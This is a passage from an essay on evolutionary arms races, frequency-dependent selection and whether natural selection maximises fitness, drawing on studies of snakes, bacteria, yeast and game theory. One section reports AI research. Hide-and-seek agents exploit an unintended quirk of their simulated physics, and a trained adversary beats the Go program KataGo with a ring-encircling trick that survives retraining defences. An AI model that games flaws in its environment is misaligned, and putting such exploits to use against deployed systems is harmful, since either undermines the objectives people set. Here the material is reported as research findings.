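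González-Forero and Gardner's model points to a possible role for learning from others. Human-sized brains evolved in the model only if extra skill kept bringing in substantially more energy as a young individual learned. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have made this possible, because a child who can learn from everyone's accumulated knowledge takes longer to run out of useful things to learn. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate model that also links learning to the growth of brains and social groups.

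### Artificial rivals

In software experiments, unlike in studies of magpies and fossils, a researcher can change the opponents, keep everything else the same, and then test the winners against opponents they have never faced.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. Two teams learned by trial and error in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and the seekers scored when one could. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, using an oddity of the simulated physics that the researchers had not expected.

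Unlike the newts and snakes, the agents had to learn different skills as the contest went on. But when the researchers gave them five new tasks that involved remembering or moving objects, hide-and-seek experience helped only somewhat more than other forms of training, and only on three of the tasks.

A program can also become extremely good through competition and still have a large gap in its abilities. The Go program KataGo became stronger than any human mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

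Its main method was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without computer help. A human professional losing this way would probably become suspicious after a game or two, but KataGo does not learn between games unless somebody retrains it.

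Retraining gave only limited protection. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on positions from the known attack, the second repeatedly trained attackers and defenders against each other, and the third used a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defenders had learned to counter particular versions of the trick, but not the trick in general.

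KataGo played an enormous number of games against itself, but its opponents were very similar and had much the same blind spot, so none of them exploited it. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a succession of rivals produces broader ability. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs compete for control of a simulated computer. A program wins by being the last one running, and it can, for example, overwrite part of an opponent's code with an instruction that makes the opponent crash.

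A program's score depends on how long it and its rivals survive. At each moment, the programs still running share the available points equally. If two programs both last for the whole battle, they score one point each. If the first destroys the second halfway through, the first scores 1.5, because it receives half the points available before then and all of them afterwards.

The researchers used a language model to propose changes to the programs and selected the versions that scored best. First they evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Collectively, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96 per cent of the human programs, but on average each one could beat or tie with only 28 per cent.

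In the main experiment, the researchers evolved a program to beat a starting opponent, then another to beat both of those, and so on. They ran this process from 96 different starting points and tested each round's winner against 317 human-written programs it had not faced in training. On average, later winners beat or tied with more of these programs than earlier winners did. One of the best beat or tied with about 85 per cent of them.

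Success against unseen programs rose even when each new program had to beat only the previous winner. When new programs faced as many as ten earlier winners instead of one, the main effect was a 77 per cent drop in circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some of the improvement may have come from additional search, since each round could build on programs from earlier rounds.

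Beating a succession of rivals made the programs better against opponents they hadn't faced, but only within one game, where all the opponents used the same instructions in the same sort of memory. Programs also tended to do best when they ran many processes at once, because an opponent had to stop every one of them to win. Running many processes protects a program against almost any attack without requiring it to solve unfamiliar problems.

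### Which kinds of rivalry favour breadth

Whether a specialist or a generalist does better can depend on how many kinds of rival they face. Suppose a specialist always beats one kind of rival but wins only 20 per cent of its contests with any other kind, while a generalist wins 60 per cent against every kind. The specialist does better if the only rivals are the kind it always beats. If there is a second, equally common kind, both win 60 per cent of their contests on average. With four equally common kinds, the specialist's average falls to 40 per cent, and the generalist does better.

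This favours broad individuals only if each individual meets many kinds of rival. If different rivals live in different places, a population may evolve several specialists instead, like the bacteria in Rainey and Travisano's unshaken flasks. The rivals also have to be around at the same time or keep returning. Kumar and colleagues kept a collection of past winners for new programs to face. In nature, past rivals aren't preserved this way, so a snake gains nothing from being able to deal with a kind of newt that no longer exists.

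Variety alone may favour only a good all-purpose defence. Flexible rivals are harder to stop this way, because they can search any fixed defence for a gap and keep exploiting it. KataGo could beat the best human players and still lose repeatedly to one trick. An animal in that position would benefit from noticing that its defence was failing and trying something else, which is a more general ability than resistance to any particular trick. But flexible rivals favour this ability only if the animal survives its first few defeats.

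Shared learning can make rivals more varied and more flexible. If one member of a group invents a better way to hunt or deceive, the others can copy it within days, and the inventor soon needs a new advantage. Copying also lets each learner acquire far more skills than it could discover alone. Human ancestors lived among companions who could learn this way, which makes rivalry a more plausible source of broad ability in our lineage than in snakes. But sharing also lets people depend on what others know. A hunter who can borrow a good spear has less need to learn how to make one, so a group can become more capable without every member becoming more versatile.

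## Why rising relative fitness need not be progress

In an arms race, each side gets better at something. Garter snakes that eat poisonous newts, for example, tolerate more toxin than their ancestors did, and would still have that advantage if the two lived side by side. But selection does not always make a lineage better at reproducing than it was before, because it compares only types that are alive at the same time. A type spreads if it leaves more offspring than its present rivals, and it can do that by making the rivals do worse.

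In the earlier example of types A and B, each type's fitness stayed the same whatever the mix, so average fitness rose as the fitter type spread. Under frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness depends on how common it and the other types are, and the fitter type can spread without raising average fitness.

### Hawks, doves and trees

The standard illustration is the hawk–dove game, which simplifies a model from *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973). Pairs of animals compete for a prize worth two extra offspring. A dove only displays, and it retreats if the other animal attacks. A hawk always attacks, and it continues until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. An injured animal has four fewer offspring.

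When two doves meet, each has an equal chance of getting the prize of 2 offspring, so each gains 1 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 2 and the dove gains nothing. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 4, an average of −1. These figures are added to the offspring that every animal has anyway, so they can be negative.

| Share of hawks | Average gain of a hawk | Average gain of a dove | Average of all animals |
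|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Almost all | −1 | 0 | −1 |

When all the animals are doves, each gains 1 on average. The first hawk gains twice as much as the doves around it, so hawks spread. As they do, the average gain falls for hawks and doves alike. Once more than half of the animals are hawks, doves do better because they avoid injury, so the population settles at half hawks and half doves, with an average gain of 0.5. Every animal would do better if all were doves, but an all-dove population cannot last once a hawk appears.

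Making injuries less severe does not solve the problem. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* point out that if the prize is worth more than the harm from an injury, attacking is the better choice whatever the opponent does. If an injury reduces a hawk's payoff by only 1, two hawks average (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, while a dove facing a hawk still gets nothing. Hawks take over completely, and the average payoff again falls from 1 to 0.5.

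Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain why animals often hold back in fights. Many male snakes wrestle without using their fangs, for example, and mule deer do not strike an opponent that has turned away. The two biologists suspected that restraint benefits the individual, whereas the usual explanation was that it benefits the species. They programmed five strategies and simulated 2,000 contests for each possible pairing. A win added 60 points, a serious injury subtracted 100, and animals that avoided serious injury earned a bonus for short contests.

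In a population of "Mice", which behave much like doves, a Mouse averaged 29 points and a Hawk averaged 80. In a population of "Retaliators", which fight harmlessly but hit back if attacked, a Hawk averaged about −18. Retaliators averaged 29 there, the same as Mice among Mice, and none of the other four strategies did better. So frequency-dependent selection does not always lower the average score, and the outcome depends on which strategies are available.

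The paper also considers contests in which neither animal can hurt the other, so the one that persists longer wins. Both lose time until one gives up. No fixed limit on persistence is stable, because a rival that holds out slightly longer always wins. Maynard Smith and Price showed that a stable population must contain a range of limits. If the prize is worth *v*, the chance that an animal is willing to pay a cost close to *x* is proportional to

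(1/*v*) × e^(−*x*/*v*)

This formula gives an average limit of *v*, but a contest ends when the animal with the lower limit leaves, and the lower limit averages *v*/2. Each animal loses that much by waiting and wins half the time, which is worth *v*/2 on average, so its net gain is zero. If the animals settled contests immediately by chance, each would gain *v*/2 on average. Selection favours longer persistence until the waiting uses up, on average, the entire value of the prize.

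The same effect can occur without contests between pairs of animals. In a textbook example, some plants in a population of bushes evolve trunks. The taller plants shade their neighbours, which weaken and leave more water and nutrients for the taller plants. But a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit. Suppose that among bushes, a bush produces 100 fruits and a tree produces 120, while among trees, a bush produces 30 and a tree produces 60. A tree produces more fruit than a bush in either setting, so trees take over, and the average per plant falls from 100 fruits to 60. The population cannot easily return to bushes, because a new bush would be shaded by the trees and produce less fruit than they do.

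Less fruit need not mean fewer plants, since most seeds never have room to grow either way. But the population has become steadily worse by the standard of fruit set, even though the favoured type had the higher relative fitness throughout.

### Rock, paper, scissors

In rock, paper, scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. Mathematicians call such a circular relationship nontransitive. The Go program that trapped KataGo completes such a cycle. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best human players, and amateurs beat the program.

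Some strains of *E. coli* form a similar cycle. Producer strains make colicins, toxins that kill other *E. coli*. A small fraction of the producer's cells burst and release the toxin, while a protein protects the rest. Sensitive strains have no protection. Resistant strains make no toxin, but they have altered versions of the surface proteins through which it normally enters. Those proteins also take in nutrients, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones, although still faster than producers. Producers therefore kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow producers. The review *Spatial structure* (2026) reports that all three coexist in natural populations.

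In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues published an experiment in which they grew the three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. They grew some of the bacteria on plates, and every day they pressed each plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which transferred a sample without disturbing its spatial pattern. All three strains persisted on the plates, in patches that followed one another across the surface.

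The researchers also grew the bacteria in shaken flasks, and on plates whose pattern they scrambled at each transfer. In both cases the sensitive and producer strains fell below detectable levels, and the resistant strain took over. The researchers' simulations suggest that the sensitive cells die out because mixing brings them into contact with producers everywhere. The resistant cells then have only the slower-growing producers to compete with. Sensitive cells would have outgrown the resistant ones if they had survived long enough.

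Ranking the strains by growth would have led to a different prediction. In one-to-one tests in liquid, resistant cells doubled only 0.59 times as often as sensitive cells, but 1.91 times as often as producers. On those figures, the sensitive strain grows fastest and the producer by far the slowest, yet the producer kills the sensitive strain.

Choosing a better score cannot repair the ranking. Suppose each strain has a fixed number, *P* for producers, *S* for sensitive cells and *R* for resistant cells, and the strain with the higher number always wins.

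1. Producers beat sensitive cells, so *P* > *S*.
2. Sensitive cells beat resistant cells, so *S* > *R*.
3. If *P* is greater than *S* and *S* is greater than *R*, then *P* > *R*.
4. But resistant cells beat producers, so *R* > *P*.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no such numbers exist. An overall grade combining growth, toxicity and resistance does not help, because it is still one number for each strain. A number can predict the winner only if it depends on which strains are competing, as relative fitness does.

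For the same reason, no quantity that is fixed for each strain can rise every time one strain replaces another. Three replacements would bring back the original strain with its original value, but the value should have risen three times. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann note in *When does evolution Optimise?* that biologists who treat evolution as optimisation usually assume a constant fitness landscape, and such cycles violate that assumption.

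The cycle among bacteria depends on how large the drawbacks are. In *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014) could arrange the same three kinds of strain in either a cycle or an ordinary hierarchy by genetically engineering their growth rates. The number of toxin producers also matters. As *Spatial structure* explains, producers rarely thrive in a well-mixed liquid when there are only a few of them, because they bear the burden of making the toxin while every other survivor also benefits from the killing.

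### Yeast that lost to its ancestor

Kerr's strains lived at the same time, so their cycle does not show that a single line of descent can cycle, with each generation of winners replacing its parents and the last losing to the first. Testing this requires a contest between descendants and an extinct ancestor, which is possible with microbes because researchers can freeze and later revive them.

Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found such a case in a yeast population that had evolved in the laboratory for 1,000 generations. They revived yeast from the start, from generation 335 and from generation 1,000, and made them compete in pairs.

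| Contest | Advantage of the later yeast |
|---|---|
| Generation 335 against the ancestor | 3.8% |
| Generation 1,000 against generation 335 | 1.2% |
| Generation 1,000 against the ancestor, predicted by adding the two | About 5.0% |
| Generation 1,000 against the ancestor, observed | Often negative, depending on the starting mix |
| Generation 1,000 against the ancestor without its virus | 4.3% |

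In *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the experiment, Greig and Ono (2021) write that "two increases made a decrease." The explanation was a virus that lives inside yeast cells and passes from mother to daughter. It produces a toxin that kills other yeast and makes its host immune to it. The ancestor had both the toxin and the immunity. By generation 335, the yeast no longer made the toxin but was still immune, so the ancestor could not poison it. By generation 1,000, it had lost the immunity too. That loss did no harm within its own population, where no yeast made the toxin any more, but was often fatal in competition with the ancestor.

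The late yeast lost that contest when it was rare, because more ancestors meant more toxin, but it could win if it started above a certain share of the population. It won from every starting mix against ancestors that the researchers had cured of the virus.

Greig and Ono explain that a toxin is worthless when every competitor is immune, and that immunity is worthless when no competitor makes the toxin. But in Buskirk and colleagues' tests, neither the toxin nor the virus itself detectably harmed the yeast. When the researchers put the original virus and a mutant that made no toxin into the same cells, and repeatedly grew new colonies from single cells, every line lost the ability to kill, evidently because the mutants were better at multiplying inside a cell. Selection among viruses had therefore removed toxin production and then immunity, even as selection among yeast cells improved the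 yeast's own genes.

Greig and Ono doubt that the result occurs only in organisms that carry a second genome. They imagine a population of rocks that evolves into paper and then into scissors. Each new form beats the one before it, but scissors still lose to rocks.

But real examples along a single line of descent are rare. Buskirk and colleagues examined 142 similar populations. About half had lost some or all of their ability to kill, and about a tenth had lost both the toxin and the immunity, but the researchers demonstrated the full loop in only one population. They also reject the best-known earlier example, a yeast experiment that reported four successive takeovers in 245 generations, because even a mutation with a 30 per cent advantage, about the strongest known in those conditions, would have needed at least 150 generations for one takeover. They think the earlier researchers had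 compared types that lived side by side, and they knew of no other case.

### Selection that ends in extinction

Hawks and trees reproduce less well than the populations they replaced, but they persist. In the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, selection can destroy the population. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A minority turn into spores, and most of the others die. Some mutants, called cheaters, produce few spores on their own. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, they produce more than their share in mixed groups because they exploit the cells that cooperate.

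In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) put mixtures of cheaters and normal, cooperating cells through several cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted alongside the normal cells. Others spread until too few normal cells remained to make spores, and the mixed groups collapsed, which Fiegna and Velicer call "self-induced extinction".

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without any change in the direction of selection. Suppose that in every mixed group a cheater is twice as likely as a cooperator to become a spore. If a population starts with 1 cheater for every 99 cooperators, it has 2 for every 99 after one cycle and 4 after two. Cheaters are in the majority after seven cycles, and after ten the cooperators make up only 9 per cent. If the total number of spores is proportional to the cooperators' share of the population,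 it has fallen by about nine-tenths. Yet a cheater is still twice as fit as a cooperator, so the cheaters' share keeps growing.

Like cheating mutants, natural strains can do this. In a second study, *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) paired nine strains from distant places, all of which made spores well on their own. In most pairings each strain harmed the other, so the mixture made fewer spores in total, and some populations died out. A strain's response to being mixed was a better guide to whether it would win than how well it made spores alone, so someone who tested the strains separately would often have picked the wrong winner.

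Cooperation survives in nature partly because cheaters often have nobody to exploit. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which also forms fruiting bodies when it starves, wild groups consist of very close relatives, so a destructive cheater mostly shares a group with other cheaters and suffers from the failure it causes. This is the effect of relatedness in Hamilton's rule. In the laboratory, researchers could let such a mutant spread by mixing unrelated amoebae and hold it in check by keeping relatives together.

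### When the winners really are better

Many adaptations also improve performance against a fixed standard. The late yeast was 4.3 per cent fitter than the ancestor when the virus had no effect, and Lenski's bacteria became far better than their frozen ancestor at growing on glucose. Successive takeovers therefore often bring improvement as well, at least in the conditions where they happened.

Even then, the size of a strain's advantage can depend on how common the strain is. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, tested five beneficial mutations from the early generations of Lenski's experiment, alone and in pairs. They started each contest from four mixes, with the strain of interest making up from about 1 to 99 per cent of the bacteria. In about 80 per cent of the contests, its advantage changed with its share, usually shrinking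 as the strain became more common.

A faster-growing strain gains ground only while there is glucose left, and the glucose runs out sooner when most of the bacteria belong to that strain. This partly explains why the strain's advantage shrinks as it becomes common. Suppose a mutant grows 10 per cent faster than its ancestor and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold each day. In Ascensao and colleagues' model, the ratio of mutants to ancestors then rises by about 58 per cent a day when mutants are rare and by about 52 per cent when they are common. Here the advantage never becomes a disadvantage, so a fixed score would still predict the winner correctly.

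Most of the mutants beat the ancestor on average, but comparing two strains by how each fared against a third was sometimes misleading. If one strain is 30 per cent fitter than the ancestor and another is 10 per cent fitter, one might expect a gap of about 20 per cent between them. The actual gaps sometimes differed from such predictions by around 20 percentage points per daily cycle. In at least two contests, a strain had the advantage when rare and the disadvantage when common. Competition for glucose cannot produce such a reversal, so some other interaction must have caused it. Such reversals can let two types coexist, as they have in one of Lenski's populations.

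In all these cases the criterion stays simple, but the ranking of traits depends on the mix of types in the population. Selection favours attack among doves, retreat among hawks and restraint among Retaliators. Immunity to a toxin is worth keeping only while some organism makes the toxin. As a favoured type spreads, it changes the mix and therefore which traits selection favours.

This makes the objective less fixed without necessarily making it broad. A Hawk has only one tactic, and the resistant bacteria took over their flask by growing steadily while the others died. Maynard Smith and Price did describe how a mixed population might favour more ability. In their simulation, the best response to a Hawk was to run away, so an animal would benefit from recognising reckless opponents. Others could then gain by faking rage, and animals that saw through the bluff would gain in turn. A reliable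 sign of recklessness would have to be hard to fake. They suggested that one such sign might be the dark fluid that runs down the faces of bull elephants in musth, a periodic state of heightened aggression.

An animal that takes part in such bluffing has to judge what another is likely to do, which is closer to Humphrey's picture of social life as chess. But the Retaliator did well in the simulation just by noticing an attack and hitting back, with no memory of earlier contests.

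## When selection maximises a fixed quantity

Trees replace bushes even though every plant ends up with less fruit, so selection does not always raise average reproduction. Ecologists nevertheless often assume that natural selection maximises fitness when they predict, for example, how animals should forage or when they should start to breed. Most population geneticists doubt that their own theory justifies this assumption. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, examines whether the two views are compatible. He first separates four claims that people may mean by "maximising fitness".

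| | Where evolution settles | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of the population | A population is stable exactly when its average fitness is as high as it can be | Selection reliably pushes average fitness upwards |
| Fitness of each individual | A population is stable exactly when every individual has the fittest traits available | Selection reliably pushes towards the point where every individual has them |

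Selection might raise average fitness without reaching the maximum, or the maximum might be stable even though selection rarely takes a population there.

Average fitness can also be at its maximum while most individuals are below the highest fitness. The gene variant behind sickle-cell anaemia is an example. A person who inherits one copy has some protection against malaria, while a person who inherits two has severe anaemia. Suppose that, where malaria is common, fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.8 with none and 0 with two. If people mate at random, the population settles when a sixth of its copies of the gene are the sickle variant. Average fitness is then 0.83, the highest that any mixture of the two variants can produce, but only 28 per cent of newborns have the fittest combination. About 69 per cent have no protection, and 3 per cent have the anaemia.

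Among trees, by contrast, average fruit production is below its maximum, but each tree has the best available trait given its neighbours' traits. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

### Two readings of Fisher's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that selection raises average fitness is what the British geneticist R. A. Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He published it in 1930 and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. According to the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, or how much individuals' fitness differs for genetic reasons. In a model that measures time in whole generations, the increase per generation is this variance divided by average fitness.

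In the first example of relative fitness, two equally common asexual types left three and four offspring per individual. Each type was 0.5 away from the average of 3.5, so the variance was 0.5², or 0.25. The theorem predicts that average fitness will increase by 0.25 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.07. After one generation, the fitter type made up four-sevenths of the population and the average was about 3.57, as predicted.

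A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to rule out any fall in average fitness. Early readers, including the geneticist Sewall Wright, understood it this way. Wright pictured evolution as a climb through a landscape in which height represents average fitness. Fisher strongly opposed this reading of his theorem, and in 1941 he constructed an example in which average fitness falls.

A small change to the figures above produces such a fall. Suppose the fitter type is a greedy plant that takes water from all the plants around it. If *x* is the greedy type's share of the population, an ordinary plant leaves 4 − 2*x* offspring and a greedy one leaves 5 − 2*x*. When each type makes up half of the population, ordinary plants leave three offspring and greedy ones leave four, as before. The variance is still 0.25, and the greedy type's share still rises to four-sevenths. But every plant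 now has less water, so ordinary plants leave 2.86 offspring and greedy ones leave 3.86. The average falls from 3.5 to 3.43. It will reach 3 when all the plants are greedy, compared with 4 when none were.

In 1972 George Price proposed a reading of Fisher's theorem on which it is exactly true. On this reading, the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that would occur if each type's fitness stayed at its old value. This part is +0.07 in both examples. Among the greedy plants, the loss of water contributes another −0.14, so the total change is −0.07.

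Sexual organisms need one more step, because parents pass on genes instead of whole genotypes. Fisher split the fitness of each genotype as follows:

fitness of genotype = average effect of one gene copy + average effect of the other + remainder

He chose the average effects that make the squared remainders as small as possible across the whole population. Roughly, a variant's average effect is how much fitness would change, on average, if a random individual carried one more copy of it. The variation in fitness that these effects account for is the additive genetic variance, and the exact theorem is

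partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance ÷ average fitness

where the partial change is the change that would follow if gene frequencies shifted but average effects did not.

Birch argues that the partial change leaves out part of what natural selection does, because selection itself changes the average effects. When the sickle variant is rare, almost every copy is in somebody with only one, so its average effect is good. As selection makes the variant more common, more people have two copies, and the average effect gets worse. This happens even though malaria is as dangerous as before and each genotype's fitness is unchanged. Some biologists have instead taken the partial change to be selection's whole contribution, with everything else due to the environment. If they were right, selection would always push average fitness upwards, even when something else pushed it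 down harder.

The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested a narrower interpretation, on which the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. This interpretation has to count the other genes in the population as part of a gene's environment. Birch replies that selection changes gene frequencies whenever it acts, so where genes interact, it can never act in a constant environment. The claim is then only that average fitness rises when genes do not interact and fitness does not depend on frequency, which biologists already knew.

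The theorem may still be useful. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, credit it with isolating the condition for average fitness to increase, which is that average effects stay constant. The mathematical geneticist Warren Ewens sees the partial change as the part one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

But *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2014) gives an example in which the partial change is a very poor guide to the actual change in average fitness. In an asexual population of constant size, individuals leave exactly one surviving offspring on average in every generation. The variance in fitness may be large, and so may the partial change, but average fitness never changes, because each improvement in the population makes competition harder by exactly enough to cancel it.

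### Genes that work well only together

Average fitness can also fall when no type affects the fitness of any other. In simple models with one gene, random mating and fixed differences in survival, average fitness reliably increases, and the stable points are maxima. The statistician P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that this no longer holds with two genes. Birch reports that in Moran's model average fitness decreases over time and the population settles far from any maximum.

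A simplified example shows how average fitness can decrease. Suppose an insect has one gene for its colour and another for the bark it rests on. Dark insects on dark bark and pale insects on pale bark leave two offspring on average, while mismatched insects leave one. At the start, half the insects are dark and rest on dark bark, and the other half are pale and rest on pale bark, so average fitness is 2, the maximum.

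The insects then mate at random, and each offspring inherits each gene from either parent with equal probability. When a dark insect mates with a pale one, half the offspring are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and average fitness falls to 1.75. Selection favours the matched insects, which produce 86 per cent of the genes for the following generation. But mating again separates many of the matching combinations, and only 68 per cent of the new insects are matched. Average fitness falls to 1.68, then to 1.65, and levels off at about 1.64.

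Selection favours the better insects in every generation after the first, but offspring can have different combinations from their parents. The low average in this example would not last. If one colour and the matching preference became slightly more common, that combination would eventually take over and average fitness would return to 2. Moran's result is stronger because his population settles away from a maximum.

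Frequency-dependent selection can also fail to maximise average fitness. In a 1967 model, the population reaches a stable equilibrium at which average fitness is at a minimum. In more recent models, a population may evolve towards a point at which every slightly different mutant does better than the established type, and then split into two types that evolve in different directions.

Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, has argued that individuals evolve the best available traits in the long run. He compares a population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before it reaches its final one. Genetic details such as those behind sickle-cell anaemia may hold the population at a temporary stop, but a new mutation can set it moving again. For example, a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia could spread and replace both existing variants. At the final stop,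 each individual's traits would be the best response to what the others do.

This argument depends on how often suitable mutations arise and how long conditions stay the same. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman's mathematics supports a similar conclusion, but they restrict it to cases where selection on a trait does not change while the population moves slowly from one genetic equilibrium to another. They expect a population in a newly colonised habitat to be near a temporary stop instead.

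### When one score can pick the winner

Suppose that suitable mutations always arise and no genetic constraints limit evolution. In *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996) asked whether evolution would then maximise any quantity that depends on traits alone.

They base their answer on invasion fitness, written *ρ*(*X*, *E*), which is the long-run growth rate of a rare new type with traits *X* in environment *E*. The environment is everything outside the individual that affects its growth, including the number and types of other members of its species. The established population, known as the residents, sets these conditions because a new type is at first too rare to change them much.

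Once the residents' numbers have settled, their long-run growth rate is zero. A new type can invade if its growth rate in the environment the residents have produced is above zero. If evolution stops, it stops at a type that no available alternative can invade.

An optimisation principle is a quantity that depends only on traits and that evolution maximises whatever limits are placed on the available traits. If one exists, a biologist can score every possible type in advance, and the highest-scoring type on any list will win. Metz and colleagues proved that such a principle exists exactly when traits "act one-dimensionally", and that traits act this way exactly when the environment also acts one-dimensionally.

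Traits act one-dimensionally if each type has a single score, *ψ*(*X*), such that a higher score helps in every environment that residents could produce. The environment acts one-dimensionally if a single number, *φ*(*E*), measures its quality for all types, so that any increase in quality helps every type. When these conditions hold, one can choose the two scales so that

a type grows if *ψ*(*X*) + *φ*(*E*) > 0 and shrinks if *ψ*(*X*) + *φ*(*E*) < 0

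Each of the two conditions leads to the other. Suppose environmental quality can be described by a single measure. As a type becomes more crowded, quality falls until the type's numbers stop growing. The lowest quality at which a type can hold its numbers steady measures its tolerance. A more tolerant type can still grow where a less tolerant resident has stopped, so it invades. The less tolerant type cannot invade a more tolerant resident, because conditions are already too poor for it. Tolerance is therefore a score that determines which type wins.

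If the higher-scoring of any two types always wins, we can give each environment a number equal to minus the score of the residents that produced it. A new type grows in that environment exactly when its score is higher than the residents', so the number works as a measure of the environment's quality.

The proof also shows that whenever evolution maximises a score, it makes the environment as bad as the available types can make it. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimisation principle. For example, if one food limits a population, the type that can live on the least food wins, and it leaves the least for any other type.

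### One life history, two answers

The quantity that selection maximises can depend on how crowding affects a population. Suppose two asexual types each breed once and then die. Type A has two young at age one, type B has four at age three, and all the young survive to breed when there is no crowding. Without crowding, type A doubles every year, a growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 a year. Type B quadruples every three years, a rate of (ln 4) ÷ 3, or about 0.46 a year. Type A therefore grows faster, even though type B has more offspring in its lifetime.

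| Effect of crowding | Type A alone stops growing when | Type B alone stops growing when | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same death rate at every age | Added death rate is 0.69 a year | Added death rate is 0.46 a year | A |
| Fewer newborns survive | Half of newborns survive | A quarter of newborns survive | B |

If crowding adds deaths at every age, type A can still grow at about 0.23 a year in conditions that stop type B from growing. In conditions that stop type A from growing, half of all animals die each year. Only an eighth of type B's young would then live to age three, so of every four young, an average of 0.5 would become breeding adults.

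If crowding affects only newborns, both types lose the same share of their young. In the conditions that stop type A's growth, half of the four newborns per type B adult survive, so each adult leaves two successors and type B spreads. In the conditions that stop type B's growth, only a quarter of the two newborns per type A adult survive, so type A declines.

Selection maximises a different quantity in each case. If crowding raises the death rate equally at all ages, selection maximises the growth rate a type would have without crowding (*r*). If crowding and the evolving trait affect separate stages of life, it maximises the expected number of offspring in a lifetime (*R*₀). Type A has the higher *r* and type B has the higher *R*₀, so no single measure predicts which type wins in both cases.

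There may be no such score even within one population if the two types affect their surroundings differently. Suppose type A mainly fills the places where newborns can shelter, while type B's slow-growing young mainly eat food that animals of every age need. When type A is established, newborn survival falls to a half, which lets type B invade. When type B is established, the death rate at every age rises by 0.46, which lets type A invade. The two types therefore coexist, and no single score can predict this because it would have to rank each type above the other.

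If the effects were reversed, with type A adding deaths at every age and type B reducing newborn survival, neither could invade the other, and whichever type arrived first would remain. The environment in these examples has two aspects, newborn survival and the death rate at all ages, and no single number measures its quality for both types.

Metz and colleagues give a more detailed example in which age at maturity evolves. An animal that matures at age *T* bears *T* − 1 young a year as an adult, so maturing later makes it more fertile but also more likely to die before it breeds. Suppose juveniles and adults both die at a rate of 0.25 a year without crowding. The paper's equations then give the following results.

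| Effect of crowding | Age at maturity that evolves |
|---|---|
| Adults bear fewer young | 5.0 years |
| More animals die at every age | 3.1 years |
| More juveniles die | 2.4 years |

Selection maximises *R*₀ when crowding reduces births, and *r* when crowding adds deaths at every age. When crowding adds only juvenile deaths, selection maximises neither, but favours the type that can withstand the highest juvenile death rate. Even with complete knowledge of the animal's body, a biologist could not predict which age would evolve without knowing the effects of crowding.

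Metz and colleagues think optimisation principles are common in published models because researchers choose, deliberately or not, scenarios that have them. The published version of *When does evolution optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008) concludes that a pure optimisation approach works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is of a particularly simple kind. The feedback cannot be that simple when types beat one another in a circle, as the toxin-producing bacteria and their rivals do.

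The result does not show how often the simple kind occurs in nature. Metz and colleagues could not say in general which biological mechanisms meet their conditions, though they easily thought of examples. Their proofs also assume populations large enough for a new type to have almost no effect at first.

### Does inclusive fitness do better?

Many biologists would name inclusive fitness as the quantity that selection maximises in every case. Hamilton argued in 1964 that selection always increases its average. Lehmann and Rousset reconstruct his argument and find that, as in Fisher's theorem, this increase is only part of the total change in the average.

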